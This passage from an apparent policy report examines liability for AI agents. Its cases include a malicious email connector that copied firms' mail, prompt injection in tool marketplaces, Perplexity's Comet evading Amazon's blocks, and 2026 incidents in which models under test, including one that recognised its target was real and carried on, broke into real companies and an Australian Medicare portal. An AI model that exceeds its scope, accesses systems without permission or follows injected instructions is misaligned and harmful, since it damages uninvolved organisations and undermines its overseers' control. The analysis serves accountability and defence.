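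Firms had trusted the tool with the full text of their assistants' emails, which might include password resets, invoices and internal memos. When an assistant called the tool to send an email, the tool sent it and reported success. Nothing suspicious reached the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference.

Koi, the security company that found the extra line, assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. From this it estimated that 300 organisations were affected and that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen each day. Koi calls these figures guesses. It also suggests that users had come to trust the tool over months, but the dates in The Hacker News (2025) don't fit that. The developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later, on 17 September. All versions together had 1,643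 downloads.

A firm that compared the package with Postmark's published code would have found the extra line. Checking Postmark's documentation would have raised doubts sooner, because Postmark says it had never put its connector on npm. Postmark could also have noticed, but it would have had to monitor where its customers sent their mail. It presumably handled the emails itself, so one unfamiliar address may have appeared as a hidden recipient for many unrelated customers.

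npm was in a better position than any single customer. It could have asked whether a developer using Postmark's name had any connection with Postmark, and one check would have protected everybody who downloaded the package. npm belongs to GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft, so Microsoft was the system deployer in the EchoLeak case and the owner of the marketplace in this one.

Koi noticed because its software flagged the change in the tool's behaviour. Koi has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells that software, but OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, independently lists the package as malicious from the same version. The entry dates from 26 September, nine days after the release. When Koi contacted the developer, they deleted the package from npm without explanation. This stopped new downloads but left installed copies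 running, and because anyone can download from npm without an account, nobody had a complete list of firms to warn.

Other malicious tools do try to manipulate the model. The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the connectors it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or a similar manipulation of the tool's instructions, as did 26% of the flagged "skills", which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a task. These are shares of the flagged components, so they don't measure how common suspicious components are.

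### Attackers, honest authors and suppliers

Anyone who sends a malicious email is already breaking the law in most countries and would ignore any further duty in a governance framework, so listing attackers as responsible parties would achieve little. Attackers still matter to the framework because everyone else has to know what attacks to expect and guard against them.

Honest authors can cause similar harm by accident. Suppose a conference organiser ends an email with "please forward this to everyone on your team". The assistant forwards the whole exchange, including an earlier message where the consultant negotiated a private discount. The organiser did nothing wrong and may not have known that an agent would read the email. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, adds that a biased search result can influence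 an agent's later actions in ways that are hard to trace to any one component. It would be unreasonable to expect everyone who writes an email or a web page to anticipate how software might misread it.

Tool suppliers and marketplaces are different because they offer their products for agents to use. They can check a publisher's identity, announce changes to the code and withdraw a product that turns out to be malicious. Most would comply with a rule requiring these steps, but a dishonest supplier would still lie, so duties on marketplaces would probably achieve more than duties on individual suppliers.

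### Should the deployer answer for all outside input?

The system deployer decides which emails, websites and tools its agent can use, and what the agent may do with them. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a general rule called the Downstream Principle. Whoever receives something can decide whether to accept it, so the receiver is responsible. If a tool misreports its results, the agent should reject them.

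The rule works well for EchoLeak. The attacker's email reached Copilot without passing through a supplier or marketplace, and only Microsoft could fix Copilot. Microsoft had also chosen to let Copilot read outside emails by default while it had access to internal files. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach by requiring high-risk systems to withstand manipulated input.

Deployers can also limit the harm when an attack on a model succeeds. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that no detector catches every injection, so the company uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which web addresses Gemini can contact. It also designs Gemini to ask the user before taking high-impact actions. Microsoft has developed FIDES, a system that blocks injections from outside text by controlling how information moves through an agent, according to PYMNTS's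 *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A link rule like Google's is much easier to test than a model's judgement, and a deployer that omits such protection can hardly blame a breach on the attacker's skill.

The Downstream Principle is less convincing for tools. The postmark-mcp connector truthfully reported that it had sent each email, which gave the agent nothing to reject. The deployer could have inspected the code, but that is often impossible with other connectors. Ox Security found that 67% of connectors ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where customers cannot verify what code is running. It could not identify a source owner for 30% of connectors, compared with 7% of ordinary npm packages. Singapore's framework for AI agents discusses contracts with tool vendors, but these don't help much when the vendor is unknown.

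Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts and the authority to act. A deployer can disconnect any tool, so it has the power and the authority. But if the tool runs on someone else's server, the deployer may lack the facts until a customer's email has leaked.

This favours giving suppliers and marketplaces duties too, though their checks have limits. Of the malicious components Ox found, 82% were already malicious in the first version it observed. Checking new components might catch many of those, but postmark-mcp was harmless at first, so a marketplace would have to check every update too. A marketplace that only lists connectors running elsewhere may know no more about their code than the deployer does. It could still refuse to list anonymous publishers, or require publishers to report changes.

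The deployer is still responsible for taking care. Someone at each affected firm installed an email tool from an unknown developer without checking whether Postmark had published it. If a client's confidential message leaked as a result, it seems right that the client can claim against the firm, which is the only party the client knows. The firm could then try to recover its losses from the developer, who would probably be hard to find and unable to pay. Unless npm has some duty to check the tools it distributes, the firm would bear the whole cost of a fraud that npm could have stopped for everyone.

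Applying the same duty to everyone who publishes code would be hard on volunteers. Many connectors are free, and a programmer who shares one as a hobby can't offer guarantees to a bank. A marketplace could ask such a programmer for a verified identity and a description of what the connector does with data, and let the bank decide whether that is enough.

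## Websites that refuse agents: Amazon v. Perplexity

A firm that publishes a connector has chosen to deal with agents, but customers can also send agents to buy from online shops that have made no such choice. Amazon wants to keep some of these agents out of its store, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over one of them. The companies disagree about whether an agent needs the shop's permission as well as the customer's.

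### How Comet shops

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser is showing, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, according to the appeal court's description in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

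The requests to Amazon come from the customer's own computer, not from Perplexity's servers. But those servers supply the directions, and they may receive screenshots of pages that show the customer's address and past orders. Perplexity is the system deployer, the customer is the user, and Amazon is a counterparty that never agreed to deal with the agent.

### What Amazon alleges

The dispute began in November 2024, a year before the lawsuit, when Amazon objected to a Perplexity feature that bought goods for subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. According to Amazon's account, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, then broke the agreement. Amazon says it detected Comet in August 2025 and complained again.

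Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, the technical details that distinguish one browser from another. Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued within days.

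In its complaint, extracted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon argues that agents create risks because they act inside customers' password-protected accounts, and that it needs to know which visitors are agents to protect those customers. The danger is real in principle, because strangers write the product descriptions on Amazon, and a description could contain a prompt injection aimed at an agent logged in to someone's account. Identification would help Amazon find the affected orders, though it wouldn't make the agent harder to deceive.

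Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" in a blog post that Insurance Journal (2025) quotes. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity also suggested that Amazon had a commercial motive, because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon could have this motive and still be right about the risks.

### A delivery app or a browser?

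Amazon thinks a business should be free to decide whether other companies' software may shop on its site. It compares shopping agents to online travel agencies that sell airline tickets and to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's refusal. Perplexity says people have a right to choose any AI they want to act for them. On that view, Comet is more like an ordinary browser, which customers use without asking a shop to approve it.

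Comet resembles both. The customer gives the order on her own computer, as she would with any browser, but a company's servers direct the shopping. A friend who borrowed her laptop to order the kettle would hardly need Amazon's consent. Amazon could reply that a friend doesn't shop for thousands of strangers at once or send screenshots of their accounts to a company. That is a good reason to regulate what Perplexity does with the screenshots, but a weaker reason to let Amazon refuse every agent, including one that keeps no data.

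### Two courts, two answers

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this reasoning to AI agents.

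On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and on her reasoning the user's permission was not enough. Her order barred Perplexity from password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

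The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal. At the June hearing, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to AI (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

On 4 August, a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the reasoning and quotes the opinion. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which covers people and companies. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so whoever used it was accessing Amazon. On the evidence so far, that was the customer. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win, because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

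The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent. The California claim failed for much the same reason as the federal one, although the California law also covers causing access. On the public interest, Judge Milan Smith wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice" and needlessly hold back a new technology.

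The panel decided who accessed Amazon, so it did not need to decide whether the user's permission prevailed over the site's. It also said that Perplexity might still be liable for the Assistant's actions under other kinds of law, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision on the grounds that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. This fairly describes who starts the task but gives little weight to Perplexity's role in directing the clicks. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a supplier of software that brokers used to buy up tickets. As he interprets the facts, the brokers operated the software but RMG helped, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses.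 He thinks a supplier that gives enough help of this kind crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line" and becomes the one who acts.

Where the software runs may therefore decide a case. If an agent ran on its supplier's servers, it could put the same kettle in the same basket, but the supplier would look much more like the party accessing Amazon. This difference makes sense for a law about access to computers, but it has little to do with whether the shop or the customer needs protection.

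### The case in late 2026

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider a panel's ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the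 suit but let the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

The panel's reasoning may not protect the phone version if it contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers. Amazon must still prove any claim that a court lets proceed, and more than a year after it sued, no court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

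On 20 September, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, without waiting for a court. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, collects account data and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop.

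Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. If so, a deceived agent couldn't reveal a password, though it might still place an order. The objection about personalisation has nothing to do with security. A customer who wants the cheapest kettle may be glad to avoid recommendations based on her shopping history.

### What identification would involve

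Shavit and colleagues suggested a consent check for the airline in their cheesecake story. An airline that wants to ask only agents for this confirmation has to know which buyers are agents, which is a reason for agents to identify themselves that doesn't depend on Amazon's interests.

Browsers already send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making a request. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Even if Perplexity had agreed, the string would have proved little, because any program can send any text. For example, Comet could identify itself as Chrome, and a scammer's agent could identify itself as Comet.

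A useful identifier would have to do more:

- It would lead to a responsible person or company. The name of a model is not enough, since thousands of unrelated apps may use the same one. On Amazon, the customer's account already shows who is buying, so the missing fact is which company's agent is acting for her. On a site without accounts, both may be missing.
- It would come with proof. The agent's supplier could publish one half of a pair of cryptographic keys and use the secret half to sign each request. The site would check the signature against the published half. A scammer could copy the name but couldn't produce a valid signature without the secret key.
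- It would include a way to reach someone who can act. A restaurant that receives a hundred bookings in a minute needs a contact who can stop the agent that night.

A signature doesn't show that an agent is behaving well, because an injected instruction can make a correctly signed agent buy the wrong thing. Signing keys can also be stolen. If an agent runs in a browser on customers' computers and every copy of the browser contains the same secret key, one person could extract the key and impersonate every copy. The supplier could avoid this by giving each copy a separate, short-lived key or by signing on its own servers.

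The identifier could also specify the limits of the agent's authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites researchers on "authenticated delegation" who want permission to be limited in scope, open to audit and easy to revoke. A customer might authorise her agent to buy one kettle for up to £30 before midnight. The shop could then refuse an order for forty kettles without guessing what she wanted.

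### Tracking and exclusion

If an agent used the same identifier on every site, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site could combine their records of one person. A supplier could reduce this risk by giving the agent a different identifier on each site and linking it to the customer only after a justified complaint. But the supplier would then hold the links, which thieves or governments might want. For an agent that only reads public pages, the loss of privacy probably outweighs the benefit. The case for identification is stronger when an agent spends money or changes a record.

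Exclusion is harder to avoid, because once an agent reliably identifies itself, a shop can refuse it with a single rule, whether the shop fears a security fault or wants its customers to keep seeing advertisements. Agent makers therefore have a reason to hide their agents, and the best-hidden agents keep their access. A regulation could require agents to identify themselves and also require large platforms to give a reason for refusing one, with a right of appeal. An identification requirement alone would give Amazon most of what it failed to get from the Ninth Circuit.

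A register of approved suppliers could also shut out people who run an open-weight model at home. They may have no company to vouch for them and no money for certification. A site could accept a signature from an unknown individual, which would still give it someone to contact, and set low limits on what that person's agent may buy.

### People who never asked for an agent

Amazon detected Comet and could afford to sue, but someone whose booking or work file an agent has changed may never learn that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo examined what can be learned from public documents about the controls on agents, including whether affected people could challenge what an agent did.

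The sample consisted of 63 items published since 2020: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One main coder recorded how clearly each item described a set of functions. To be rated as clearly describing a way to challenge an action, an item had to describe a route to review or a remedy. A feedback form alone did not qualify.

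| What the coder looked for | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

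Shi and DiFranzo found that nearly half of the items clearly recognised effects on outsiders, but usually without a procedure for telling those people or letting them object. The only item with a clear way to challenge an action was about contestable AI in general and did not describe a working agent.

These counts don't show how many real agents lack such procedures. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed documents rather than a representative sample, and they don't report having a second coder check their work. Companies may also have controls they don't publish, and a researcher testing whether an agent can fill in a form has little reason to describe a complaints process. In a separate word search, terms about tools and records appeared far more often than terms about checks, repair and appeals. But Shi and DiFranzo took the search terms from their own coding scheme, so the search offers only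 modest extra support.

The study is more useful on what outsiders need. If an agent cancels the wrong passenger's flight, its operator may have a complete log, but the passenger can't see it and may not know it exists. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that someone in this position may need to know only what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. If the agent had identified itself to the airline, the airline could pass most of this on, so an identifier would help outsiders as well as the business the agent dealt with.

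### What a site can do for itself

Blocking is the quickest remedy, and a site can use it without going to court. It works only when the site can recognise the agent, and Perplexity's update showed that a block may not last long. A site that tightens its checks will also block more human customers by mistake.

A site's terms of service can require agents to identify themselves, and the August ruling left Amazon free to enforce its terms. But those terms are an agreement with customers, so the simplest penalty is to close a customer's account. That customer may not have known about the rule, and the shop loses a buyer. Eric Goldman worries that if many sites wrote such terms, people would have to check their permission for every site they visited or risk legal trouble. He also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear and that a site needs some legal power to keep out hostile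 visitors.

Suing an agent's maker under the federal hacking law now looks unlikely to succeed in the Ninth Circuit when the agent runs on the customer's computer. Contract and tort claims may work better, at least for a company with Amazon's money. None of these steps gives a site a reliable way to detect a well-disguised agent or make an unknown supplier answer a complaint. Amazon at least knows which customer sent Comet, but the agents that broke into organisations in 2026 had not been sent by any customer of those organisations. A guesthouse that receives ten false bookings from an unlabelled agent can cancel them, but it may have only the names on the forms to go on if it wants to complain.

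## Outside testers and the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several companies and an Australian government health portal. The break-ins happened during tests, which measure what a model can do, or training runs, which aim to improve it. Rules for deployed products may not cover them, because the agents weren't working for customers. An outside contractor set the conditions in some cases, and in every case the organisations harmed had never agreed to take part.

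### A simulation connected to the internet

Irregular, a security firm, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Developers often switch off some safeguards for these tests so that testers can measure what a model could do for a criminal who got round its refusals.

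On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies Irregular as the contractor in all three cases. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

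- In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 entered that company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
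- In the third, a research model that Anthropic was testing internally looked for targets outside the simulation and entered an unrelated company's application.

Anthropic found these six runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Irregular also puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If each run had an independent one in 10,000 chance of an intrusion, 10,000 runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Irregular has several large customers, so even a fault this rare was likely to harm someone eventually.

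### Whose configuration was at fault?

The other three developers soon had similar cases to report.

| Developer | Organisations entered | Made public in 2026 | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 3 | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access |
| OpenAI | 1 | 4 August | A misconfigured testing environment |
| Meta | 1 | 6 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
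| Google | 3 | September | Unintended internet access during Irregular's test |

These add up to eight, but the number of separate organisations is probably lower. OpenAI (2026) and Google both reported a case in which the fictional target had a real company's name, and Irregular says that models from several customers were involved in that case.

Meta blamed Irregular most directly. In a statement quoted by CTV News, it said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular's mistake. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source as saying that the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

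Anthropic said that neither company had known about the open connection, and that both could have read the records of the runs more thoroughly. Checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs live would also have helped. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which CyberScoop reported on in mid-August, accepts that the firm unintentionally left internet access on and attributes the name clash to human oversight. Its engineers normally check fictional names against real ones, but they missed this domain, which was not widely known. Irregular also points out that someone can register a matching domain after the engineers have designed a test. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objects that these explanations imply three different causes and that only one can be right for this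 test. Irregular could settle part of the question by saying when the real company registered its domain.

The two companies also disagree about the extent of the problem, with Irregular tracing it to "a single evaluation scenario" and Anthropic counting three. A badly chosen name explains only the first of Anthropic's incidents. The other two required only an open connection, so a better name check would not have prevented them.

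Every developer also has an interest in blaming the configuration, since a configuration error doesn't reflect badly on its model. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said Gemini had stopped itself each time, and that the company had no need to announce the intrusions because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini had already entered three companies' systems before it stopped. Anthropic's research model also stopped once it concluded its target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Irregular's open connection made that attack possible, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued.

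### The user of a model under test

In the Irregular tests, two companies shared the roles of system deployer and user described in OpenAI's white paper. Irregular built the simulated network, chose the target's name and ran simulations. Anthropic supplied the model without its usual safeguards, and its prompt contained the false statement about internet access. Irregular looks most like the deployer, and either company could count as the user.

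Both companies changed how the agent behaved. Anthropic thinks Claude might have acted differently if the prompt had said that it did have internet access, and probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. Writing that list would have taken almost no effort, but a British test in the same month showed that it wouldn't have been a complete solution.

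The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access during a test so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but did not specify how they could use the open internet. AISI later found 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models.

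AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. The earliest Irregular intrusions happened in April, but nobody noticed them until July. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, and that monitoring is hard because logs from a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. The first point is reasonable, but internet access makes monitoring more important. The second is less persuasive when an agent that should be offline contacts an outside address, because that contact is suspicious whatever the agent does there.

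Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not say in their accounts what their contracts required of the tester. Their promised changes suggest that important terms were vague. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on a test's scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. Irregular plans a clearer process for recording each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. If the contracts had covered these points precisely, a "misunderstanding" about whether the machines were online would have been much less likely.

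### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model entered a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Accounts of the intrusion mention no outside tester. OpenAI had given the model a research task in an internal training and evaluation environment. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* says the task was to find out how much public money was spent on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it went into the portal without permission, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

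OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user in this case. Normally, a deployer can notice a developer's mistake, and a user may notice mistakes by either. When one company has all three roles, those checks disappear unless it creates internal substitutes. The only other party involved was the Australian government, which did not know a test was taking place.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion happened, by emailing a publicly available address. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, which covers a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his evidence by apologising. Asked why the company hadn't contacted ministers directly, he said staff had seen the breach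 as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI may not have been the only one to delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays and worries in Canberra.

### Who had to tell the victims?

An organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or check what is missing. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. If the agents had identified themselves, the organisations might have noticed and known whom to call, but for most of each run the agents took the real systems to be part of the exercise.

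Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, noticed that hundreds of OpenAI agents had attacked its systems over about two and a half days in July. The agents were supposed to stay inside a research environment. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned what they had done only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

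Hugging Face's warning led to the discovery of the other cases. OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them three days later. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website. OpenAI might not have learned about this intrusion so soon if it had not disclosed the one at Hugging Face.

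That sequence is a good argument against Google's decision not to announce its intrusions, even though Google made sure the three companies knew. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Other testers could have learned from an earlier announcement, and Google could have made one without naming the victims.

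Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions" and would support mandatory disclosure. This suggests that OpenAI saw no existing rule setting out whom it had to notify, or by when. Data protection laws commonly require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, so a breach can go unreported if that organisation hasn't noticed it.

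A rule could instead require any tester or developer who finds evidence of an intrusion to tell the victim within two days, even if nobody has settled who was at fault. This would produce some false alarms, but Kwon said that OpenAI had learned to inform people even with partial information. The deadline also looks achievable, since shortly before the hearing OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours.

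### California's case and other inquiries

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General accuses them of unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance (a danger or obstruction that affects a whole community). The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also argues that outsiders should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments.

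California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing and obstructed the state's investigation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

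The state seems to want up-to-date safeguards more than a fine. It is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted every loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. But the state is also asking for an order to change OpenAI's practices and for the surrender of any profits from them, and these could have much larger effects.

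The case may not clarify what a contractor owes to victims, since the state has named only the two OpenAI entities, though it left 100 places for defendants it may add later. ImmuniWeb, a security company, considers it unsettled whether the tester, the developer or both have the main legal obligation to organisations that a model enters during a test. It adds that under a California law in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used a harmful AI system cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence. Irregular used the models, so this would presumably apply to it as well as to its customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues more generally that unpredictability is a poor excuse, because published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions.

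The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches and is considering further regulation. In the United States, a coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI to be transparent about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Changes to testing

Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on safe testing. Anthropic said it would monitor its test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously. It also began talks with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, about a review with access to all the transcripts. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it now monitors models in real time during training,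 with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and that it is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025.

OpenAI also announced on 16 November that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). One of these evaluators could notice an open connection that both the developer and its contractor had missed, if it had access to the logs and the authority to stop a test.

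Making testers pay for every intrusion would encourage them to be careful, but one serious accident could ruin a small firm. Developers might then do more of their testing in-house. The Medicare case gives little reason to think that in-house testing would be safer, and the shift would remove one of the few outsiders able to see a model before its release. Requiring testers only to isolate the test, watch it and report what goes wrong would keep independent testing affordable. The developer would still be responsible for the model it supplied and the safeguards it removed.

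## European Union law on suppliers and third parties

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to more parties than OpenAI's paper lists. The Act calls them operators, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a copy of its definitions, names six:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
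- A product manufacturer sells an AI system with its own product and under its own name, such as a lift with an AI safety sensor.
- An authorised representative acts within the Union for a provider based outside it.
- An importer is based in the Union and brings to its market a system that bears a foreign firm's name.
- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available there.

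The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets out these definitions in a table for businesses. Under them, the firm behind the scheduling app is the provider, whereas it is the deployer in OpenAI's paper. The consultant who uses the app for work is the deployer. If she used it to plan a birthday party, she would have no role under the Act. Reed and colleagues call the Act's terms unhelpful because they want a separate word for businesses that adapt a model before it reaches its user.

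Most of the extra roles come from product safety law, which regulates finished goods from the factory to the shop. They cover the firms that bring an AI system to its buyer, but mostly not the firms that supply its parts.

Companies that develop general-purpose models, including those inside most agents, have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must document the model for the authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation for those firms must cover the model's limitations and the infrastructure and tools it needs.

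A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to produce either set of documents, unless the model is among the most powerful. This exemption makes sense as support for open research, but it may leave the hosts who most need good instructions with no right to them, because people unknown to the developer install open-weight models on their own machines.

### Where hosts and chip owners fall

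A company that only rents out chips is not an operator under the AI Act, because it does not develop an AI system, put its name on one or use one under its own authority. If Amazon rents bare servers to a model host, the Act gives Amazon no role in what the host runs. Amazon is still the provider of its own assistant, Alexa+.

A host's legal position depends on what it sells. A developer can place a model on the market through a cloud service or by download. The Act defines placing on the market as making the model available in the Union for the first time, so a host that later offers the same model under the developer's name is not the model's provider.

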